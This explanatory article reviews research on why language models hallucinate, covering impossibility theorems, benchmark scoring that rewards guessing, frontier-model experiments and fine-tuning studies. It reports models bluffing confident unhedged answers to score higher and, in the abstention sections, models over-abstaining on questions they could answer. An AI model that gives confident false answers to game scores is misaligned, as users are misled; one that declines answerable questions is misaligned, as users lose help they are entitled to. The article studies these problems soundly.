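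The is-it-valid argument covers errors that come from a poor model. If a type of model can't separate valid texts from errors even with the best training, it will generate errors too. For example, a trigram model uses only the previous two words, "out of", to finish the sentences "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". Its probabilities for "her mind" and "his mind" therefore can't differ between the two sentences, so its average error rate is at least 50%.

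A similar problem can affect current models when they count letters. OpenAI asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 every time. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, not as separate letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out first and correctly counted one. Since the two models probably had similar training data, the difference suggests that a better model can remove this kind of error.

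The theorems leave out other causes of error. Real training text contains falsehoods, which a model may repeat. Users ask questions unlike anything in the training text, such as whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead. Some problems, such as decrypting a well-encrypted message, take too much computation for any model. These would add to the minimum error rate.

Other departures from the ideal setting could lower the hallucination rate. Many facts are only partly arbitrary. For example, if someone eats the same lunch every day, a model can guess Tuesday's lunch from Monday's. Kalai and Vempala's proof also assumes that each document contains at most one fact, and they say models may hallucinate less when documents contain several.

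The bound is also hard to apply to a commercial model. Developers rarely publish their training data, and counting the singletons would also require recognising the same fact in many different wordings. The theorems explain why a pretrained model gets obscure birthdays wrong and capitals right, but they don't predict the hallucination rate of any particular chatbot.

They also do not explain faithfulness errors, in which a model misreports a document it has been given. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why a model must make these errors, because a system that can check its answer against the document could discard the mistakes.

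## Do the impossibility theorems show that hallucination is inevitable?

The impossibility theorems show that no computer program can answer every possible question correctly. A program can still avoid stating falsehoods by declining to answer, although on some subjects this means giving up correct answers. None of these theorems predicts how often a chatbot will be wrong about the questions people actually ask.

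### A world chosen to contradict the model

The best-known claim of inevitability comes from Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They conclude that hallucination is an innate limitation of language models, whatever their architecture, training data or prompts. Because nobody has a formal definition of correctness for real language, they work in a simplified "formal world":

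- The truth is a function f that gives exactly one correct output, f(s), for every input s. It is computable, which means that some program could work out f(s) for any input in a finite time.
- The model h is also a computable function, and it always produces an output. Its behaviour changes as it trains on examples of f.
- The model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f(s) on at least one input.

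This definition is much wider than the usual ones, which require a plausible falsehood. Under it, a model hallucinates if it answers "It's Paris" or "I don't know" when f requires "Paris". In other ways the formal setting is easier than real training, because the model can train on any number of examples, all correct, for any finite amount of time.

The proof uses a diagonal argument, a method Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Suppose one program can list all the models in some set and another can list all possible inputs. The table shows the first three models and the first three inputs, with numbers as the answers.

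| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **4** | 7 | 3 |
| Model 1 | 4 | **9** | 3 |
| Model 2 | 5 | 7 | **2** |
| Truth that makes each model wrong once | 5 | 10 | 3 |
| Truth that makes each model wrong infinitely often | 5 | 10 | 4 |

The first row of truths adds one to each answer on the diagonal. Model 0 is then wrong about input 0, model 1 about input 1, and so on down the list, but model 0 is still right about input 2. For each input i, the second row takes the largest answer given by models 0 to i and adds one. Model 0 is then wrong about every input, model 1 about every input from input 1 onwards, and model 2 about every input from input 2 onwards.

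In the full proof, each stage of a model's training has its own row. A model trained on j examples never appears before row j, so its training examples are already fixed when the construction reaches its row.

In this way, Xu and colleagues prove three theorems about computably enumerable sets of models, which are sets whose members a program can list.

- Theorem 1: for every computably enumerable set of models, there is a computable truth f such that every model in the set hallucinates.
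- Theorem 2: for every such set, there is a computable truth f such that every model in the set hallucinates on infinitely many inputs.
- Theorem 3: for every computable model h, there is a computable truth f such that h hallucinates on infinitely many inputs.

In Theorems 1 and 2, there is a single ground-truth function f that every model in the set gets wrong on some inputs. Existing language models all belong to one such set because they run in polynomial time, meaning that their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. In Theorem 3, f has to depend on the model, because every computable f has at least one computable model that is never wrong about it, namely the program that computes f.

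Theorem 3 therefore rules out a single training procedure that would produce a perfect model in every possible world, but leaves open that each world has a perfect model of its own. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with rankings, such as a ranking of films. Suppose a model has learned part of a ranking from examples and must compare two films the examples leave out. Whichever film it puts first, some ranking fits all the examples and contradicts its answer. The model can't work out the answer, so "I don't know" would be the right reply, but the formal definition counts that reply as a hallucination.

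### Does the result apply to real models?

Xu and colleagues argue that the formal world is part of the real one, so its limits must apply to real models. But real-world facts don't change to contradict a model, so the argument works only for questions whose answers the model cannot compute.

A model limited to polynomial time cannot answer some questions correctly. One example from the paper is to list every string of length n made from two characters. There are 2ⁿ of these, over a trillion when n is 40, so the model cannot list them all once n is large enough.

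Another example is deciding whether a program will eventually stop or run forever, which is Turing's halting problem. If a model always answered correctly, someone could write a program that runs the model on its own code and then does the opposite of what the model predicts. A computable model that must answer yes or no will therefore be wrong about some programs, even though nobody chose the correct answers to contradict it.

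The diagonal argument uses nothing specific to language models. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that whether a function is computable doesn't depend on the device, the algorithm or the training data. The argument therefore applies to calculators and databases too, and to people if human reasoning is computable. In this sense, a calculator hallucinates if the correct answer to 2 + 2 is defined as 5. The argument therefore can't explain why chatbots in particular invent court cases.

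Xu and colleagues accept that a model that always abstains will never hallucinate, although this doesn't fit their formal definition. But they argue that once a model answers a question from outside its training data, it will hallucinate in some formal world. That world may be nothing like ours. If a model correctly adds 3,417 and 2,885, a sum it has never seen, and declines every other new question, it hallucinates only in worlds with different arithmetic.

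The impossibility theorems don't account for hallucinations on problems within a model's computing power, as the papers that prove them acknowledge. Many of the most familiar hallucinations are of this kind. Looking up a birthday takes almost no computation, so the theorems don't explain why a model invents one.

Xu and colleagues also call Theorem 3 "inapplicable" to a model that uses a database, a search engine or another outside source. The theorem covers only models that learn about f from training examples, and these sources supply information about f in another way. Xu and colleagues think these sources could be an effective remedy, but leave open how well they would work on real tasks at scale.

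Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, claim to prove that retrieval offers an "absolute escape". They model retrieval as an oracle, an imaginary device that can answer even questions no program can answer. Their theorem is that, for some choice of correct answers, every ordinary model hallucinates but a model with the oracle never does. The proof defines the correct answers as whatever the oracle gives, so a model that copies the oracle is right by definition.

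Unlike an oracle, a real search engine can make mistakes. If the collection of documents is fixed, the model, the search software and the documents together form a computable function, so the diagonal argument applies to the whole system.

Shi and colleagues also make an argument about memory, which is closer to everyday errors. A model of finite size can't reproduce more information than it can store, so it may invent details when someone asks for the exact words of a paragraph from *1984*. But it could also reply that it doesn't remember the passage.

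### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

Suzuki and colleagues accept that every model must make infinitely many errors in the worst case. They also prove a stronger version, in which every computable model makes infinitely many errors on the same ground truth, and an input can have several acceptable answers. This ground truth can't be computable, because a program that found an acceptable answer to every input would be a model that never hallucinated.

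Their objection is that the number of inputs that cause errors doesn't determine how often errors happen. In a lecture with the same title as the paper, Suzuki gives an example in which the inputs are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and input k has a probability of (1/2)ᵏ⁺¹. If a model is wrong about every input from number m onwards, its error rate is:

(1/2)ᵐ⁺¹ + (1/2)ᵐ⁺² + … = (1/2)ᵐ

When m is 20, the model is wrong about infinitely many inputs, but those inputs make up fewer than one in a million of the questions it receives.

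Suzuki and colleagues then prove that a suitable training method can make the probability of hallucination as small as anyone likes, whatever the truth is and whatever people ask. The theorem has these conditions:

- The training questions are independent samples from the same distribution as the questions the model will receive later.
- Every training answer is acceptable, and how it was chosen depends only on its question.
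- There are enough training examples. To know in advance how many are enough, the developer also needs some information about how long the questions tend to be.

The training method in the proof, Rote Memorizer, stores every question with its answer. It repeats the stored answer when the same question comes up again and otherwise returns an empty reply. With enough examples, almost every question it receives is already stored.

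The amount of data this takes grows exponentially with the length of the questions. There are 27²⁰, or about 4 × 10²⁸, possible strings of 20 characters made from 26 letters and a space. Suzuki and colleagues show that in the worst case no other training method needs much less, because if the answers follow no pattern, knowing some of them doesn't help with the rest. They present Rote Memorizer as a tool for the proof and don't recommend using it.

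The theorem therefore doesn't show that hallucination is negligible in current models, but it does show that if hallucinations are common, the cause must be the data or the training method, not the diagonal argument. This is consistent with the singleton bound, which concerns models whose training data leaves many facts out. The first condition is also hard to meet, since people keep asking about new events.

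Rote Memorizer's empty reply can count as a hallucination under the definition Suzuki and colleagues use, but most people would call it an abstention. In the ordinary sense of the word, the program never hallucinates, even when it has so little data that it can't answer many questions.

### What does it cost to generate only valid statements?

Other theorems set a weaker requirement than giving the one right answer to every question. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) ask only that a model eventually produce nothing but valid statements. They describe a game about "languages", meaning sets of strings, such as all grammatical sentences or all true statements.

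The game starts with an infinite list of candidate languages. An adversary secretly picks one of them, K, and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, eventually revealing them all. After each string, the generator must produce one that the adversary hasn't revealed. Nobody tells the generator whether its strings are valid. It succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces belongs to K.

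In an older version of the game, the player has to name K. In 1967, Mark Gold proved that this is impossible in general, even for quite simple families of languages. But Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation is possible for every countable list of infinite languages (a list whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on).

To see why generation is easier, suppose each candidate consists of the positive multiples of some whole number, and the adversary has revealed 12 and 24. K could be the multiples of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12. These examples don't determine which, but the generator can still produce 36, which belongs to all of them.

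*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) outlines the general algorithm. At each step, the algorithm finds candidate languages that contain every string revealed so far and arranges some of them in a chain, with each language contained in the one before. It then generates from a language far along the chain, and it can look further along as the game goes on. K eventually joins the chain and stays there. Every language after K is a subset of K, so any string from those languages is valid.

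This doesn't contradict Xu and colleagues' result, because the generator only has to produce some valid string at each step, whereas their model must give the one correct answer to every input.

The generator gives up breadth, which is how much of the language it covers. If K is the set of even numbers, 14 is also valid, but a generator that has seen only 12 and 24 can't safely produce it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare the algorithm's early errors, when it generates too broadly, to hallucination. Later it may draw on ever smaller parts of K, which they compare to mode collapse, where a model produces only a narrow range of outputs.

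Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, ask whether a generator can, after enough training, have both validity (it produces nothing outside K) and full breadth (it can produce every unseen string in K). They prove that this is impossible for any collection of languages in which the player can't learn to name K, which includes most interesting collections. Their theorem covers generators for which a program can check whether a given string is a possible output, including all models that write one token at a time.

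The proof shows that such a generator would make it possible to name K. Someone could take the strings in order and check whether each is a possible output or already in the training data. Every wrong candidate would eventually disagree with the results on some string, leaving K. Since naming K is impossible for these collections, the generator can't exist.

Kalavasis and colleagues prove that the result still holds if the generator may miss a finite number of valid strings, provided that it eventually stops changing. But if the training data also includes labelled examples of invalid strings, a generator can achieve both validity and full breadth for every countable collection. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that feedback in post-training could serve the same purpose as these examples.

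Other researchers have measured how much breadth a valid generator can keep. One way is to order the strings of K, for example by importance, and track, as n grows, the share of the first n that the generator ever produces. According to *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), the original algorithm's share can be zero, but another algorithm guarantees a share of one half for every countable collection, the best possible guarantee.

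The limit of one half comes from the rules of the game. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, explain that the adversary can claim about half of the strings first, even if the generator knows K from the start. If the generator produces nine strings for each one the adversary reveals, the limit rises to 90%. By this measure, avoiding errors does not reduce the share of strings the generator can claim in the long run.

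The adversary may also leave out part of K, as real training text leaves out many facts. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) proves that the largest share of K that a valid generator is then guaranteed to cover is half the share the adversary reveals. If the adversary reveals 60% of K, the guarantee is only 30%.

An average can hide large gaps, such as a topic that never appears in the output. Kleinberg and Wei therefore also use a stricter measure that requires good coverage in every sufficiently large region of the language. Even when the strings lie along a line, the best guarantee can be anything from zero to one half, depending on the candidates. A generator given K could always reach one half in this case, so any shortfall arises because the generator isn't told which statements are valid. In two or more dimensions, the best possible coverage of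 one candidate may require worse coverage of another.

Some results allow errors to continue forever but limit how often they occur. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, prove that every error rate above zero, up to 100%, is the lowest achievable rate for some collection of languages. For one collection, the adversary can stop any given algorithm from ever producing a valid string.

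These minimum error rates apply only to uncountable collections, whose members can't all be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. If every candidate has a finite description, such as a grammar or a program, the collection is countable and the generator can eventually stop making errors. The results therefore don't imply a minimum error rate for chatbots.

### How much can a system answer without ever being wrong?

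In the generation game, the player must always produce something. By contrast, Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, considers a system that can answer yes, answer no or abstain. Only a wrong yes or no counts as a hallucination. Imamura asks how many questions such a system can be guaranteed to answer if it must never be wrong.

One example uses the axioms of ordinary arithmetic, assuming that they don't contradict each other. Let A be the set of statements that the axioms prove and B the set of statements they disprove. Kurt Gödel showed that some statements belong to neither set. Imamura's theorem implies that no program can answer yes to everything in A, answer no to everything in B, and always respond in a finite time, even if it may abstain on the rest.

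The proof is short:

1. Suppose the program exists, and let S be the set of statements to which it answers yes.
2. S contains all of A and none of B.
3. Anyone could use the program to check whether a statement is in S, so S is a computable set that separates A from B.
4. Logicians proved long ago that no computable set separates A from B, so the program can't exist.

A program can get close by searching for a proof of the statement and a proof of its negation at the same time. If either exists, the search will eventually find it and the program will answer correctly. But if neither exists, the search never ends, and the program can't distinguish this case from one where the proof is very long. With a time limit, the program could abstain, but it would also abstain on some statements that the axioms settle.

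The theorem does limit abstention, but it doesn't show how large the loss must be. Developers could add any finite number of missing answers to a lookup table, and the remaining statements might be ones nobody would ask about. Imamura notes that the result is about the worst case and doesn't estimate how often real systems hallucinate.

The obstacle also disappears for simpler subjects. If the statements involve only addition and not multiplication, a program can in principle settle every one of them. Xu and colleagues nevertheless list this subject, called Presburger arithmetic, among the problems prone to hallucination, because the time needed grows at least doubly exponentially with the statement's length. A system with limited time could not settle some long statements, but it could still avoid errors by abstaining on them.

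### Innate limitation or avoidable error?

Xu and colleagues show that hallucination is inevitable in the sense that a model can't be right about everything in every possible world. This is compatible with OpenAI's statement that hallucinations are not inevitable, which means that a model doesn't have to answer everything and can abstain when uncertain.

| Meaning of "inevitable" | What researchers have proved | Effect of allowing abstention |
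|---|---|---|
| The model must make some error somewhere | For every computable model, there is a world in which it does (Xu and colleagues). If it must answer yes or no to every halting question, it also does in ours. | A model that always abstains makes no false statements |
| The model must make errors at some minimum rate | A calibrated pretrained model has a minimum rate close to the singleton rate. Generators have one for some uncountable collections (Panigrahi and colleagues). | The minimum for pretrained models can vanish if the model abstains more often than its training text does |
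| The model can't avoid errors without giving up valid answers | This is true of full breadth for many collections (Kalavasis and colleagues) and of some questions in logic (Imamura) | Abstention prevents the errors, and the lost answers are its cost |

OpenAI's argument refutes inevitability in the first sense, as long as "I don't know" doesn't count as an error. It doesn't show that a model can stop hallucinating and remain just as useful. To do that, the model would have to recognise which of its answers are wrong, and the probe that made Llama abstain on SimpleQA also removed many right answers.

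That loss occurs with current models and the signals researchers can read from them, but none of the theorems makes it necessary. A program with an accurate list of birthdays could give every date on the list and decline to answer about anyone else. It would never state a false birthday or lose a correct answer it had.

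## Why do finished models guess instead of saying they do not know?

Most of the tests that developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses therefore scores higher than an equally knowledgeable model that says "I don't know" when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is a main reason why hallucination persists after pretraining. They show that the scoring rewards guessing, but they don't show that it caused today's models to guess. Fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know also produces false answers, as experiments have shown directly.

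### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

If only right answers earn a point, the expected score of an answer is its probability of being right. Suppose a model is asked for the birthdays of 1,000 obscure people and has no information about any of them. Guessing dates at random would earn about three points on average, because each guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, while abstaining would earn none.

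Kalai and colleagues prove that the same holds for any question and any beliefs about the answer:

1. A question has a finite number of plausible responses, and the grader accepts at least one that isn't an abstention.
2. The probabilities that the grader accepts each of these responses therefore add up to at least one.
3. At least one of the probabilities must be above zero, so that response has a positive expected score.
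4. Every abstention scores zero, so abstaining is never the best choice.

The proof doesn't depend on how the model works. As OpenAI points out, it also applies to a model with a search engine, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search doesn't find the answer. Better models won't remove the incentive, because some questions will remain unanswerable, such as the birthday of someone who never made it public.

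The proof assumes that the grader never accepts an abstention, but a few tests are designed to accept one. For example, "I don't know" is the correct answer to a question in the Bias Benchmark for QA that describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing the scene of a bombing and asks which of them probably planted the bomb.

### How ten influential benchmarks treat uncertainty

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks that appeared on four popular leaderboards in June 2025 to see how common right-or-wrong grading is. Two of the leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing benchmarks. The other two are for SWE-bench, a test of software repair, and Humanity's Last Exam.

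| Benchmarks | What earns credit | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | Choosing the right option | None |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Choosing the right option or matching the reference answer exactly | None |
| Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | An answer equivalent to the reference answer | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Choosing the right option or giving an equivalent answer | None |
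| IFEval | Text that follows the instructions | None |
| SWE-bench | Code that passes the tests | None |
| WildBench | A language model's rating from 1 to 10 | Some |

Even WildBench may favour a hallucination over an honest "I don't know". Under its scoring instructions, a response that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way gets 3 or 4 points, and most abstentions would fit that description. A fair response with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

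Bluffing can raise a model's score even more than the proof implies. Language models grade the answers on four of the ten benchmarks, and such graders sometimes mark a wrong answer correct, particularly a long one.

Ten benchmarks are a small sample. The full HELM collection has hundreds, and some of them accept "I don't know". But developers report results on the benchmarks that people follow. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, included GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that more hallucination tests would help much, because a model that did well on them by abstaining would lose points on the better-known benchmarks.

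### A comparison of two models

Kalai and colleagues use two small OpenAI models' results on SimpleQA to illustrate the problem. The last column of the table is for a hypothetical model that always abstains.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% | 0% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% | 0% |
| Unanswered | 63.2% | 2.6% | 100% |
| Score with no penalty for errors | 16.0 | 20.6 | 0 |
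| Score with one point off per error | −4.8 | −56.2 | 0 |

GPT-5-mini is 4.6 percentage points less accurate than o4-mini but gives less than a third as many false answers. If a correct answer earns one point, deducting about 0.08 points for each false answer would tie the two models, and any larger penalty would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

If each error loses a full point, both models score worse than the model that never answers. At this penalty, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 50%, and GPT-5-mini gets about 43% of its attempted answers right.

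o4-mini's higher accuracy doesn't mean that it knows more. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini left only 1.5% of the questions unanswered and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini had attempted about 62% more of the test but gained only 5.8 percentage points of right answers, so roughly one in eleven of its extra guesses succeeded. Most of its earlier abstentions had avoided a false answer.

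### Telling the model what an error costs

Penalising wrong answers is an old idea, used in India's engineering entrance exam, the JEE, and in earlier versions of the American SAT. Students know the penalty and can decide when a guess is worthwhile. When researchers penalise a language model for wrong answers, they usually apply the penalty during scoring, without mentioning it in the question.

Kalai and colleagues call a test that doesn't tell the model how errors are scored a closed rubric, and one that does an open rubric. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and an error −L, a model with probability p of being right has this expected score for answering:

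p − L × (1 − p)

This is positive when p is above the threshold t:

t = L / (1 + L)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the model should always guess. If they lose 1, 3 or 9 points, it should answer only when it is more than 50%, 75% or 90% confident, respectively.

The test can also reward abstention instead of penalising errors. At a penalty of 3, a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and an error −3. Adding 3 to each score and dividing by 4 gives 1, 0.75 and 0. This doesn't change when a model should guess, and Kalai and colleagues use the rescaled scores in their experiment because they find them easier to understand.

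The main reason to state the penalty for a wrong answer is that no single penalty suits every use. A wrong expansion of an acronym does little harm, but overstating how many people an elevator can carry could be dangerous. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, without quantifying the differences. If the penalty is hidden, a model that guesses readily will do best under some penalties, and one that often declines to answer will do best under others. Stating the penalty in the prompt lets one model adjust how readily it answers and do well under all of them.

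OpenAI calls this ability behavioural calibration. Researchers can test for it by comparing a model's right and wrong answers at different confidence thresholds, without asking the model for a confidence percentage. OpenAI proposes adding such instructions to established benchmarks, including SWE-bench, so that the scores developers already compete on would no longer reward guessing.

### The experiment with four frontier models

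Kalai and colleagues then tested whether open rubrics would make a simple method of reducing hallucination worth adopting. The model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers are consistent. If they are, the system gives the first answer, and otherwise it outputs "I don't know". This method is similar to those that compare ten or more sampled answers, but it takes less computation.

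They ran it on all of SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-4.1 graded the answers. Each table cell gives the average score without the consistency check, then with it.

| Model | Closed rubric, no penalty | Closed rubric, one point off | Open rubric, no penalty | Open rubric, one point off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
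| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, shown in the first column, but it removed many more errors than right answers. For GPT-5, the share of wrong answers (the difference between the first two columns) fell from 44% to 14%, while the share of right answers fell by 7 percentage points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check, even though it removed two thirds of GPT-5's errors.

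Under the open rubrics, the check raised every score. It also raised every score in the second column, where the models didn't know they would lose a point for an error, so most of the reversal comes from the penalty itself and not from telling the model about it. The third column has no penalty, so abstaining makes no sense there. The model instead chose the better of its two answers, which added only one or two points.

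Stating the penalty in the prompt had an effect even without the consistency check. With one point deducted per error, it raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. With one exception, the models abstained more each time the stated threshold rose. But the overconfidence described earlier still lowered their scores. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9.

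When the prompt did not mention scoring, Gemini 3 Pro left about 1% of the questions unanswered, Grok 4 about 4%, GPT-5 about 7% and Claude Opus 4.5 about a third. When the prompt told the models to guess, Opus's accuracy rose by 9 percentage points and the others' by at most one, because they were already answering nearly every question.

It isn't entirely clear which OpenAI model the experiments used. The article names GPT-5, while *Reproducing the experiments*, a guide to the accompanying code, lists GPT-5.2. The difference doesn't affect the argument, which is based on comparing each model with itself.

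### Did the scoring cause the guessing?

The experiment shows which behaviour a scoring rule rewards, but not that scoring made models guess. Testing that would require training or selecting otherwise identical models under different rules, which Kalai and colleagues didn't do. They argue that developers in effect optimise benchmark scores at every stage, including when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. This is plausible, and it fits the finding, described in the section on calibration, that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers makes models overconfident. A reward that counts only right answers favours guessing, as the benchmarks do.

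But the incentive can't fully explain why models guess, because developers who face the same leaderboards have released models that decline to answer at very different rates. Claude Opus 4.5 declined a third of the SimpleQA questions and Gemini 3 Pro almost none. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, both from OpenAI, differ even more. A developer that wants a more cautious model can evidently build one if it accepts lower accuracy.

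Open rubrics might also improve test scores more than they improve everyday answers. People rarely tell a chatbot how bad a mistake would be, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that closed rubrics better match real use in this respect. A model could learn to abstain when a prompt mentions a penalty and keep guessing when it doesn't, so someone still has to decide how cautious the model should be by default.

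The article discloses that three of the four researchers behind it work or used to work for OpenAI. An AI company has some interest in an explanation that puts part of the blame on public benchmarks instead of its own training choices. But the proof and the benchmark review don't depend on trusting the company, and anyone can repeat the experiment for about $2,800 in model queries.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

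Post-training can also teach a model to give answers it has no basis for. If an example answer in supervised fine-tuning states a fact the model didn't learn in pretraining, learning to imitate that answer trains the model to answer without knowing.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this idea on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They used questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. To find out what the pretrained model knew, they had it answer each question 170 times, with varying examples in the prompt. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer, which happened for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

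The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than those it already knew. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training at the point of best performance, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts had done almost no harm, because the model hadn't yet learned most of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on new questions had dropped. A simple formula describes the pattern:

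Accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the fine-tuning set made up of known facts that the model has learned to reproduce, and U is the same share for unknown facts. If the set is half known and half unknown facts, the predicted accuracy is 40.6% when the model has learned all the known facts and none of the unknown ones. It falls to 36.4% once the model has learned all the unknown facts too.

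Fine-tuning also made the model worse at recalling facts it had known well. The easiest questions were those the pretrained model had got right with every prompt. A copy fine-tuned only on unknown facts answered 95.6% of them correctly when training stopped early, but only 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question missing from the fine-tuning data, so learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies.

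Gekhman and colleagues studied only one model and short answers, but later work supports their findings. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned new facts. Accuracy stayed level when the researchers left out the new facts, which is good evidence that the new facts caused the fall. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites controlled studies with similar results for long answers and for individual claims in instruction data.

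At least two explanations have been proposed for why learning one fact can make a model get another wrong. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a study in which newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts. For example, a model might name a town it had just learned about when asked about a different place. The paper also describes a 2024 study in which fine-tuned models responded to unfamiliar questions with the kind of response used for unfamiliar facts in their training examples. If those examples contain confident answers, the model learns to answer confidently when it doesn't know.

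This second explanation suggests a remedy. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", and long training then no longer reduced the model's accuracy on the questions it still answered. Developers can also leave unfamiliar facts out of the fine-tuning data. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta matched the fine-tuning examples for its Llama 3 models to what the models had learned in pretraining. Developers seldom publish their data, so it is unknown how many of the hallucinations in today's chatbots come from unfamiliar facts in fine-tuning.

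### Do people reward confident answers?

If people prefer confident answers to hedged ones, reinforcement learning from human feedback will favour confident answers whether or not they are right. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), citing earlier work, states that human raters often have this preference and that the reward model learns it when trained to predict their ratings.

The evidence here is weaker than for fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes the effect of human feedback on hallucination as still debated, and post-training did improve GPT-4's factuality. Some errors have nothing to do with a willingness to guess. In that paper's tests, models took a mistaken reasoning shortcut even though they could state the relevant facts when asked directly.

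Finished models tend to present their guesses as plain answers. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, but hedging was still a poor guide to whether an answer was right. Of the unhedged answers, 40.2% were wrong, and the wording separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56.

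Some of the questions left out who or what they were about, so any direct answer required guessing the meaning. Of 471 answers to such questions, 52.0% were wrong, and only 27 stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing. This could be because human raters prefer confident answers, or because right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for pointing out that a question is unclear.

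## Can models be trained to abstain, and what does it cost?

Developers can train a model to abstain, and in several experiments with small open models this training removed more than half of the false answers. The share of right answers lost ranged from almost none to nearly all, depending on the method and the test. When scoring penalized errors, trained models still did worse on some tests of obscure facts than a model that never answers.

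### Trading right answers for fewer errors

Suppose a model faces 100 questions. It has a 95% chance of being right on each of 40 questions, 70% on each of another 30 and 30% on each of the last 30. If it answers everything, it should get 38 + 21 + 9 = 68 right and 32 wrong. If it answers only when its chance is above 50%, it should get 59 right and 11 wrong. At a threshold of 75%, it answers only the first 40 and should get 38 right and 2 wrong.

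The first step up avoids 21 errors and loses 9 right answers. The second avoids 9 errors and loses 21 right answers, so it is worthwhile only if an error does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

These figures assume that the model's confidence scores correctly identify each question's group. The table shows the results when the scores are less informative. In the third column, half of the scores in each group are accurate and the other half are shuffled among themselves. In the last column, all the scores are shuffled.

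| Questions answered | Accurate scores | Half shuffled | All shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 68 right, 32 wrong | 68 right, 32 wrong | 68 right, 32 wrong |
| 70 | 59 right, 11 wrong | 53 right, 17 wrong | 48 right, 22 wrong |
| 40 | 38 right, 2 wrong | 33 right, 7 wrong | 27 right, 13 wrong |

Training can therefore reduce errors by making the model answer less often, which here always loses some right answers, or by making it better at selecting which answers to withhold.

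### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

The simplest method is to show the model examples of abstention. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, tested a version called R-Tuning, which has three steps:

1. Sample 256 answers to each training question.
2. If none of them is right, replace the reference answer with "I don't know".
3. Fine-tune the model on all the questions, including those that keep their true answers.

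Llama 3.1 8B was trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested without documents. False answers fell from 44.5% to 39.5%, but right answers fell from 40.1% to 25.8%, so the model lost almost three right answers for each false answer it avoided.

The results were worse on other subjects. On the GSM8K school mathematics problems, the fine-tuned model abstained 91.3% of the time, and its correct answers fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. Abstaining may not explain all of this loss, because ordinary fine-tuning without abstentions also reduced correct answers, to 16.3%.

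Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, found a clearer case of over-abstention, where a model declines questions it could have answered. They fine-tuned the same Llama model on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, and tested it on multiple-choice science questions. A copy trained on ordinary answers got 77.6% right. The R-Tuning copy abstained on 87.8% of the questions and got 10.3% right.

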